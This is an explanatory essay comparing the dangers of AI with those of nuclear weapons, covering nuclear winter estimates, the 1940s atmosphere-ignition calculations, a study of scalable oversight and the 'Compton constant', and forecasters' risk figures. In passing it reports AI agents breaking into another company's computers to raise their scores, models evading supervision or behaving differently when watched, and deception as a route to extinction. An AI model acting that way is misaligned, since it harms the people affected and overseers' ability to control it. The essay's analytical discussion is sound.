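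Self-driving cars show how the two arguments fit together. Deciding when to brake is a task that should go to whoever does it best. Whether to ban human driving is a political decision, because voters have to weigh lives against the freedom to drive and the cost of a new car. An AI can estimate how many people a ban would save, but voters or their representatives should decide whether to impose it.

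Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks works well for a single decision like this, but less well when the tasks add up. Suppose a welfare office lets AI check one kind of claim, then every kind, then answer appeals, and finally draft the rules. Each step saves money and reduces mistakes, and nobody votes to be governed by AI. The minister can still switch the system off, but claimants would then go unpaid for months because the staff who knew how to do the work have left. This is gradual disempowerment again, and this time the argument for handover justified almost every step.

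Software development at Anthropic raises the same difficulty. Amodei wrote that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding. But The Straits Times notes that he didn't say where the line should be. It also reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. People may still supervise all of that work, but the percentage doesn't show whether they understand it well enough to notice when they should stop it.

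Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* takes the argument from legitimacy further than Amodei does. It argues that if a technology will change everyone's life, a democratic process should start by deciding whether to build it, and no one has voted on that. Amodei told CBS in September that a group of democratically elected governments might eventually help oversee the technology, but he expected that to take years. The objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta, whose companies are building systems that will shape people's future even though their leaders also say people should decide it for themselves.

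## What is compared when AI is compared with the atomic bomb

People who call AI more dangerous than the atomic bomb don't all mean the same thing by "more dangerous". They usually have in mind something deadlier than people slowly losing their influence to AI, since those people might still live long and comfortable lives.

Whether an airliner or a motorcycle is more dangerous depends on what "dangerous" means. An airliner can do more damage at worst, because one crash can kill hundreds of people. A motorcycle is more likely to kill its rider on any given mile. An airline passenger has less control, since he can't steer or brake. Motorcycle accidents are harder to prevent, because a government can inspect every airliner but can't follow every rider. Similarly, calling AI more dangerous than the atomic bomb could mean that it could do more damage at worst, that a catastrophe is more likely,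 that people have less control over whether one happens, or that governments would find it harder to prevent.

### What the best-known speakers meant

In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He didn't explain how. The book is about a machine that people can't control and that might wipe them out, so he probably meant that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons and that its worst case would be worse. International Business Times UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) notes that he made the comparison again in 2018. That time he complained about prevention, telling an audience in Texas that nobody would let just anyone build a nuclear warhead and asking for public oversight of AI.

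RIA Novosti reports that in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development, Musk replied to his old post, noting that it was twelve years old. When someone asked him that month how AI could threaten humanity, he said it would be bad if AI took over military systems and ordered, for example, a nuclear launch (TRT Haber, *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, in Turkish). In that scenario, the deaths would still come from nuclear weapons, and AI would only add a way of launching them that people don't control.

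The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't rank these risks, though people sometimes cite it as if it put AI level with the bomb or above it. Someone who believed that nuclear war was far more likely could still sign it.

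In a social media post, Yudkowsky gave seventeen reasons for considering artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, a much more serious danger than nuclear weapons. One concerns the worst case, since a realistic war between two nuclear powers would not kill literally everyone. Most of the others concern control and prevention. He says nuclear weapons aren't smarter than humanity, don't copy or improve themselves, and work in ways scientists understand. He adds that the factories are fairly easy to spot, governments have sensible plans for the danger, and there aren't dozens of start-ups trying to build bigger warheads.

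The list compares an existing weapon with a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky's first reason, for example, applies only if somebody builds a system smarter than humanity.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also signed the 2023 statement, but his warnings in autumn 2026 were mostly about misuse. Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reports his claim that early in the year AI became able to help a bioterrorist and to power a crippling cyberattack. He said that designing a new pathogen used to take the resources of a state, but small groups could now do it. The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction* reports that when he was asked on television whether AI could end all of humanity, he replied that it could "drive events that cause a billion deaths" but that it was hard to get to 100 per cent. Panduro (2026), in *Bill Gates med ny advarsel*, quotes him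 in Danish translation as saying that AI makes nuclear weapons look like nothing.

This is largely the tool view. The weapon Gates described is "the combination of people with ill intent using the latest AI tools", and International Business Times' *Bill Gates Calls AI Self-Regulation 'Insane'* reports that he thinks misuse is the greater risk in the near term. He doesn't hold the view consistently, though. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI could 'kill billions' if used by bad actors, Bill Gates warns*, he calls AI an "intelligent species", which implies that it is more than a tool.

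A billion deaths is also fewer than some scientists expect from a large nuclear war, so Gates's remark about nuclear weapons is wrong if he was comparing worst cases. It makes more sense as a claim about prevention. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), he said the American government has plenty of people who understand nuclear weapons but is "playing catch-up" on AI. He also wished it were easier to tell someone designing a drug from someone designing a biological weapon.

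Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought both companies were behaving recklessly. He compared AI with nuclear weapons on control, telling Fox News that people know how to control nuclear weapons but "don't yet know how to control AI" (NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Explains Why AI Is Bigger Threat Than Nukes* (2026)). He also thought AI's worst case was worse, since his resignation post, which The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reproduces in part, warned that AI could kill everyone. His warnings were about future systems. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he says that present ones pose no imminent threat and are safe for everyday use.

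The first half of Coxon's comparison makes nuclear weapons sound a little safer than they are. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, but a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from doing so. Engineers could examine that switch and build a better one, but nobody can yet do the same for whatever makes a language model cheat.

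### The two technologies, property by property

In these remarks, the speakers relied on differences between AI and the atomic bomb, and those differences don't all support the same conclusion about which is more dangerous. None of the speakers compared how likely the two catastrophes are.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | AI | Which looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a human decision | A leader must order a launch and crews must carry it out | An agent can start an attack that nobody ordered | AI |
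| Copying | Somebody has to build each warhead | Anyone with the file can copy a model | AI |
| Raw materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Many specialized chips to train a model, far fewer to run one | AI, once a model is public |
| Detectability | Plants, tests and missiles are hard to hide | Big data centres are visible, but what runs in them isn't | AI |
| Makers' understanding | Good for the explosion, poorer for the climate | Poor | AI |
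| Speed of harm | Minutes for the blast, years for famine | Seconds for a cyberattack, weeks for an epidemic, decades for lost influence | Nuclear weapons |
| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation restrains governments | May not restrain a hidden user or a misaligned system | AI |
| Civilian benefit | None from a warhead, some from reactors | Very large | AI is harder to restrict, but gives more in return |
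| Demonstrated harm | Two destroyed cities | No mass deaths | Nuclear weapons |

**The need for a human decision** protects people from nuclear weapons because few people can order their use and others can refuse to carry out the order. Neither safeguard applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even when a person does decide, as in Gates's example of the bioterrorist, that person may be one of a very large number of users. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, while ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. If just one in ten million of those users wanted to kill as many people as possible, there would be 80 of them.

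A trained AI model is harder to contain than an atomic bomb because it is easy to copy. A second Hiroshima bomb would have required as much enriched uranium as the first, whereas a second copy of an AI model takes only as long as copying a file. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, considers this a major difference because fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights are public. The contrast is fair for existing models but weaker for new ones, because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model and even fewer can make the chips. A government could therefore restrict who trains new models, but it couldn't recall one that thousands of people had downloaded.

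Causing the harm may also require materials. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993. It had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died. An AI system might have pointed out the mistake, and Gates worries about that kind of help. But to kill a billion people, a group with a good design would still have to make the pathogen, keep it alive and spread it.

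Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, and seismographs can detect nuclear tests. This doesn't always work. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before admitting to them in 1993. But a government that knows roughly how many warheads its rival has also knows roughly what they can do. Singer (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that outsiders can estimate a rival's data centre capacity but not much else about its AI. Experts disagree about what public models' test scores mean, and it is even harder to judge how a secret military system would perform in battle.

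Yudkowsky's claim that people can calculate how powerful a nuclear weapon will be before setting it off is usually true. But in March 1954, American designers expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. They understood the wider effects of nuclear weapons even less well. Scientists didn't publish the first calculations of nuclear winter until 1983, when the two superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads.

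The makers of the bomb knew much more about it than AI developers know about their models. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it couldn't happen. AI developers have no comparable calculation to show that a more capable model will be safe.

Nuclear weapons kill much faster than AI would. A missile can destroy a city within seconds of arriving. Software can also do damage in seconds, but a cyberattack mostly kills people indirectly, for instance when a hospital loses power. An epidemic would give governments weeks or months to close borders and develop vaccines. But slower harm is easier to deal with only if people notice it, and they may not notice that they are losing control of institutions until that control is hard to take back.

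Deterrence works on attackers who have something to lose and expect their victims to identify them. Singer notes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to its 3,700, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. A small group that released a pathogen might hope to stay anonymous or not care about dying. A misaligned AI system with copies of itself on many computers would be even harder to threaten, since nobody knows what it would count as a loss. Governments and companies that misuse AI do have something to lose, so deterrence would still work on some of the people Gates worries about.

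A warhead's only use is to threaten or destroy. An AI model can help a farmer identify a crop disease from a photograph, and Gates told NPR that hundreds of thousands of farmers in Asia and Africa already use such tools. The same model may help to design a medicine or a poison, depending on the request. Nuclear physics also has peaceful uses, but nobody can turn a power station into a bomb just by typing something different. AI's benefits are one reason it is harder to control than warheads, because people would lose much more from a ban.

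Counting rows in the table doesn't show whether AI or the atomic bomb is more dangerous. Nearly all the properties on which AI looks worse concern control and prevention, and they matter only if AI could do damage on the scale of nuclear weapons. Being easy to copy, for example, doesn't make a harmless program dangerous.

### How many people each could kill

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the nuclear worst case in *Nature Food* in 2022. They considered wars in which burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out and it blocks sunlight for years. They used a climate model to calculate how much colder and darker the world would become, and crop and fishery models to calculate how much food it would lose. They then worked out how many people each country could keep alive on the remaining food, assuming that international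 trade stopped.

In the smallest war scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people and send up 5 million tonnes of soot. By the end of the second year, another 255 million people have no food. In the largest scenario, the United States, Russia and their allies use 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, which produce 150 million tonnes of soot. About 360 million people die in the attacks and more than 5 billion die of hunger, most of them in countries that were not attacked.

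Later work on crops has given similar results. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated that the world's maize harvest would fall by about 7 per cent after a small nuclear war and 80 per cent after the largest. Damage to the ozone layer could raise the larger loss to 87 per cent.

The amount of soot is much less certain. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere, with little effect on the climate. Robock and others replied that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. The number of deaths would also depend on whether countries kept trading, slaughtered livestock early and grew hardier foods, which might prevent much of the famine. Five billion people could plausibly die, but the true number might be much lower.

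No comparable model exists for AI, because nobody knows what the relevant systems could do. The closest attempt is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organization. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this using three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

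Nuclear war was the least convincing of the three routes to extinction. Even if an AI system set off all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. If it aimed the warheads at the most flammable targets, the fires would still produce less soot than the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs. There also aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction.

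They couldn't rule out the other two. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, so an AI system would have to find the survivors or stop them from recovering. It could also manufacture gases that trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, until the planet became too hot to live on. In either case, the system would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
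- control over important physical systems, such as factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping without noticing the plan;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

No present system has all four. The first is the most open to dispute, because Yudkowsky and others think AI could kill everyone as a side effect of using the planet's resources, without aiming to. Such a system would still need the other three.

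AI therefore has the worse worst case, but only if systems far more capable than today's are possible and somebody builds them. Nuclear war has a worse worst case than the kind of AI misuse Gates describes. He guesses that such misuse could kill a billion people, while Xia and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war fought with existing weapons could kill five billion.

### A known danger and a conjectured one

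In *AI vs The Bomb* (2023), the philosopher Don Howard argues that comparing AI with the atomic bomb is neither valid nor helpful. Scientists know exactly how nuclear weapons kill, he says, and decades of war games have shown which actions could lead to a catastrophe, but he finds no scientific basis for predicting that AI could cause human extinction.

Howard is right that the two kinds of evidence are very unequal, but he overstates the evidence about nuclear war. He writes that a war between the United States and Russia would kill nearly all higher plants and animals, and that "rock-solid science" supports this. Xia and colleagues found that billions of people would starve, but more than a billion survived in their model.

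Nobody has seen a nuclear winter or a takeover by AI, but scientists have seen most of the steps to a nuclear winter happen separately. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. After the volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, particles in the stratosphere cooled the northern hemisphere so much that harvests failed the following summer. For AI, researchers have seen some of the early steps, such as agents that broke into another company's computers to raise their scores, but not the later ones, such as a system that could run power stations and chip factories without people.

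Howard also accuses people who warn of extinction of an "apocalyptic fallacy". An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss:

expected loss = *p* × *L*

If *L* is infinite, the result is infinite even when *p* is one in a trillion, and the person can no longer weigh this danger against any other. This is a sound objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad, but people can worry about extinction without doing that. Eight billion deaths is a finite loss, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death. The fallacy could also apply to nuclear weapons, since Howard himself calls them an existential threat.

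A conjecture can also become fact quickly. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The example shows that it is unwise to wait for a danger to be demonstrated if the first demonstration could destroy a city. It doesn't show that AI will follow the same path, since most frightening conjectures never come true.

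Other critics accept the nuclear comparison but think people focus on the wrong part of it. *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. It describes harms that spread through connected systems in complicated and uncertain ways: disinformation creates distrust, social media algorithms increase polarization, and synthetic media weaken democratic debate. It also warns that thinking of the AI threat as one sudden explosion could revive the all-or-nothing attitudes that made the nuclear arms race dangerous.

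Nuclear winter is a good comparison for gradual disempowerment, in which one institution's decision to replace people affects the next. But nuclear winter would follow an obvious event, while people might never agree on when they began to lose control to AI. Some of AI's present harms are also far less severe than starvation. For example, even if AI has made elections much nastier, voters can still hold another one.

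### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

AI could increase the risk of nuclear war, so the two dangers are less separate than comparing them suggests. Singer, who writes about military technology, thinks people worry about the wrong scenario. He discusses a King's College London study in which language models acted as leaders in simulated crises and used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them, but he doesn't expect a real government to give a machine that role.

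He has several reasons. Engineers still struggle to build systems that an enemy can't fool with false data, and they have no real nuclear wars to train those systems on, as Wiener had warned. An American law calls for a person to stay in the loop, and the Chinese and American presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 requests from the Chinese military for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions. Above all, he thinks politicians have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand AI the most important decision of their lives.

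That is persuasive about formal authority, but a president can keep the authority and still depend on AI for the facts. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If an AI system had combined the data from every sensor into a single confident warning, he might have had no grounds to question it. A leader relying on such a warning would be like the engineers who approve a plan for the electricity grid without being able to check it.

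Singer identifies three ways AI could lead people into a nuclear war. The first is an arms race in which neither side will accept coming second. Governments have often tolerated having weaker forces than their rivals. Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, yet its navy fought the British to a draw in 1916. But political leaders now tend to believe that a country that falls behind in AI will lose everything, perhaps permanently. A government that believed this might attack while it still could, even if the belief was false.

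The second is miscalculation. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers, and then in missiles. They were wrong both times, even though spies could photograph and count these weapons. AI is harder to measure, so mistakes about it could be larger. It also gives governments better ways to deceive one another, and Singer notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online.

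The third is speed. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and decide how to respond. Singer says that weapons that use AI to help them glide and manoeuvre at great speed avoid detection for longer and could cut this to less than ten minutes. He may exaggerate the change, since satellites can detect the heat of a launch long before radar detects the weapon, and missiles from a submarine near the coast could already arrive in about ten minutes. But a country with few warning satellites would have less time than before, and a frightened leader is more likely to act on the first advice he hears.

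AI could also weaken deterrence by helping armies find missiles that used to be safe. Suppose a country hides 20 missiles on lorries, and its rival can destroy any missile it finds. If the rival has an independent chance *q* of finding each one, its chance of finding them all is *q*²⁰. When *q* is 50 per cent, this is about one in a million, which is too low for a sane leader to attack. If AI analysis of satellite pictures raised *q* to 95 per cent, the chance would be about 36 per cent. In a crisis, the rival would then have a reason to fire first because it might win, and the country hiding the missiles would also have a reason to fire first because it might lose them if it waited.

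The numbers are invented. A country whose missiles became easier to find could build more of them, add decoys or put them on submarines. AI might also make false alarms rarer by spotting a faulty sensor that people had missed. Even so, AI could cause a nuclear war by changing what leaders know, what they fear and how long they have to think, even if people still give every order. That is easier to imagine than Musk's scenario, in which a machine orders the launch.

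## How likely each catastrophe is estimated to be

A worst case matters less if it is very unlikely. A large asteroid could kill everyone, but few people worry about one because they hit so rarely. Nuclear war and an AI catastrophe are harder to judge, since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war and no AI system has taken power over people. The physicists who built the atomic bomb also worried about a catastrophe that had never happened, but they could calculate whether it was possible.

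### Whether the air could burn

In 1942, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He was thinking of the nitrogen that makes up most of the air, because two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists there, worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Bethe described these events in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

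Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first explosions. Fusion would heat the air, but very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei and the radiation escapes. For each temperature, the three physicists calculated a safety factor:

S = energy lost per second / energy produced per second

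If S is above 1, the air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, that each fusion released nearly the maximum possible energy, and that all of it stayed in the air nearby. Even then, the safety factor (energy lost divided by energy produced) never fell below about 1.6. Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, notes that at 11 billion degrees, fusion would produce only a thousandth of the energy lost. The factor fell to 1.6 only at roughly ten times that temperature. A real bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of degrees.

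A bomb would also have to heat a lot of air. The particles released by fusion can travel about 57 metres before they stop, so they would carry most of the energy out of a smaller fireball. To heat a ball of air with a 57-metre radius to the dangerous temperature, a bomb would have to split about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. The Hiroshima bomb split less than one kilogram.

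The physicists still concluded that more work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

### Compton's three in a million

In a 1959 article about a conversation with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. People who write about AI often cite this as a model of how to treat an extreme risk.

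The story may not be true. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview really took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote in the 1970s, "it is simply impossible." According to Time, he had earlier been more cautious, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

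The figure has also changed as writers have repeated it. Horgan gives it as one in three million, but a 2025 paper on AI gives it as three in a hundred thousand, which is ninety times larger.

Bethe had a good reason to object to any such figure. The calculation compared two rates of energy and found that one was always larger. It gave no probability of disaster, so a figure like three in a million could only be the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

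The limit, whoever invented it, is stricter than it may sound. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Governments at war routinely accepted operations that would kill more people, though not operations that could kill everyone.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Nuclear physicists did make serious mistakes. The bomb tested at Bikini in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes that about 40 per cent of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers thought the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but the fastest neutrons split it too and produced more tritium. Fallout came down on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and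 one of the boat's crew died.

Mistakes could also make a bomb weaker than intended. Five weeks later, another bomb in the same series yielded 0.11 megatons, when its designers had expected about one.

The designers of the bomb tested at Bikini underestimated its yield by a factor of about 2.5, which is more than the smallest safety factor in the ignition report. The comparison is a little unfair, because they were making their best guess, while Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger. But exaggeration protects only against dangers people have thought of, and the Bikini designers had left out a reaction that mattered.

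Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking such mistakes into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the expert has argued correctly. Suppose a report puts that chance at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is still unlikely, so the reader gives that another one in a thousand. The total is

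0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the expert is wrong.

The chance that the expert has made a mistake is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many mistakes never lead to a retraction.

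This makes extremely small probabilities almost meaningless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophes. The chance of a mistake in the argument for such a number is far greater than the number itself.

A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, reanalysed the ignition problem and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require both twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

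The correction matters much less when the original estimate is large. Ord and colleagues say it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. But it matters a great deal for a claimed proof that AI can't take over. If someone is only 80 per cent sure of the proof and would otherwise put the risk at 5 per cent, their overall estimate is 1 per cent, not zero.

### The Compton constant

Nobody can calculate a safety factor for AI, because researchers have no list of what a superintelligence could do or what would stop it.

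In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to start work on numerical safety standards for AI like those for nuclear reactors. American regulators limit the chance of damage to a reactor's core to one in 10,000 a year. The paper calls the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control the *Compton constant*. It applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence, and it differs from the probability of extinction because people could lose control and survive. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author, is known for his warnings about AI.

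They studied whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They rated the systems on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the stronger side's rating is higher by *d* points, the weaker side's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

At a gap of 400 points, this is 1 in 11. Engels and colleagues gave each system one rating for supervising and another for evading supervision, then fitted lines to show how both skills rise with general ability.

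They used these lines to estimate how well supervision would work in stages, with a trusted system supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages has an 80 per cent chance, the whole chain has a 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, chance.

Engels and colleagues estimated that supervision of a system 400 points above its first supervisor in general ability would succeed between 9.4 and 51.7 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of task. Success was generally less likely when the gap in ability was larger. Tegmark went further in public, putting the chance that a race to build such systems would end in a loss of control above 90 per cent.

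The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- The fitted lines continue beyond the systems that the researchers tested.
- Each stage is independent, so a mistake at one stage doesn't make the next more likely to fail.
- A model that someone has told to deceive its supervisor behaves like one that has its own reasons to.
- People's ratings of chatbots are a fair measure of general ability.

Engels and colleagues admit that their tests were much simpler than real supervision. Even the best result is less encouraging than it looks, because a supervisor guessing at random would have been right half the time in that test.

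Konopinski and his colleagues also made assumptions, but they knew which ones exaggerated the danger. In the AI study, nobody knows whether the assumptions make the result too high or too low. Real systems might hide their intentions better than models told to deceive, but real companies could use people, simulators and separate computers as well as a chain of AI supervisors. The study offers a useful method, but it doesn't show that people would have a 90 per cent chance of losing control.

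It also makes a good point about repeated risks. If a company runs the same risk *p* again and again, at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control falls by half after

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) × τ

If a company takes a risk once a year, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each time, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe reaches 50 per cent in about six and a half years. If the chance each time is 1 per cent, this takes 69 years. A safety record of a few years is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

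### Estimates from people who judged both dangers

Without a calculation, people have to rely on judgement. The most useful estimates come from people who judged both dangers in the same way, because someone who is generally pessimistic will probably be pessimistic about both.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and about one in a thousand from nuclear war. An existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, even if people survive. A war that killed five billion people wouldn't count if the survivors could eventually rebuild. This definition is part of the reason Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times higher than his estimate for nuclear war.

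In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a tournament with 169 people and published the results in 2023. Participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They exchanged arguments for months before giving their final estimates of the chance of extinction and, separately, of a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The expert figures in the table come from specialists in each danger, and the tournament figures are medians.

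| Who | What would have to happen | By when | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | An existential catastrophe | Within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |
| Experts | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Experts | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% | 8% |
| Superforecasters | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.1% | 4% |

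The tournament's superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, but only half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Which danger looks greater therefore depends on which of these estimates is quoted.

Everyone gave these figures before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of the tournament's other predictions can now be checked. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this doesn't show that they underestimated the chance of extinction. In a later review, the institute found no clear link between how accurate people had been about the near future and how worried they were about 2100.

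The institute has since studied each danger separately. In 2024 it published a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 skilled forecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said about 5 per cent and the median forecaster 1 per cent. These estimates aren't comparable with the tournament's, because 10 million people are about 0.125 per cent of humanity, while the tournament's threshold was 10 per cent. The survey also covered about twenty years, while the tournament covered nearly eighty.

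In another 2024 study, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent weeks reading and discussing one another's arguments. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1 per cent. The institute had picked people who disagreed, so these figures don't reflect general opinion, but they show how little a long discussion can change people's minds. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. Even the sceptics thought a very bad outcome fairly likely over that period, so much of the disagreement was about how soon it could happen.

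### The estimates of 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that the company's staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, says that he put the risk at more than 10 per cent over the next decade. Franzen makes clear that this was Hubinger's personal estimate of the risk of human extinction.

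In October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who had published theorems about power-seeking, estimated a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years. The celebrity news site RadarOnline reported this in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), which lists several of his reasons, such as the possibility that AI will behave differently when it knows someone is watching. These are reasons to worry, but they don't explain why the chance should be one in three rather than one in thirty.

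These estimates are further from Ord's than they look, because they cover only ten years. If a danger has a probability *P* over *T* years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

By this formula, Ord's 10 per cent over a century is about 0.1 per cent a year, Hubinger's 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, and Turner's estimate is about 4 per cent a year. The formula is reasonable for comparing estimates but not for predicting the risk in a particular year, because people who fear extinction from AI mostly expect the risk to rise as systems become more capable. Stuart Russell told AFP that such fears aren't about current systems, and that he thinks people's misuse of AI is the higher risk over the next year or two.

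Hubinger's figure is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit. If Hubinger is right and Compton's limit was sensible, the companies should stop. But the figure comes from Hubinger's own judgement, and he belongs to a small group of people who chose to work on this danger because they took it seriously. Journalists are also more likely to report a frightening number than a dull one. Geo News adds that some sceptics think such warnings help AI companies attract investors by making their products seem powerful. That is possible, but it is a poor explanation for the estimates of Turner, who had left Google, and Ord, who is a philosopher.

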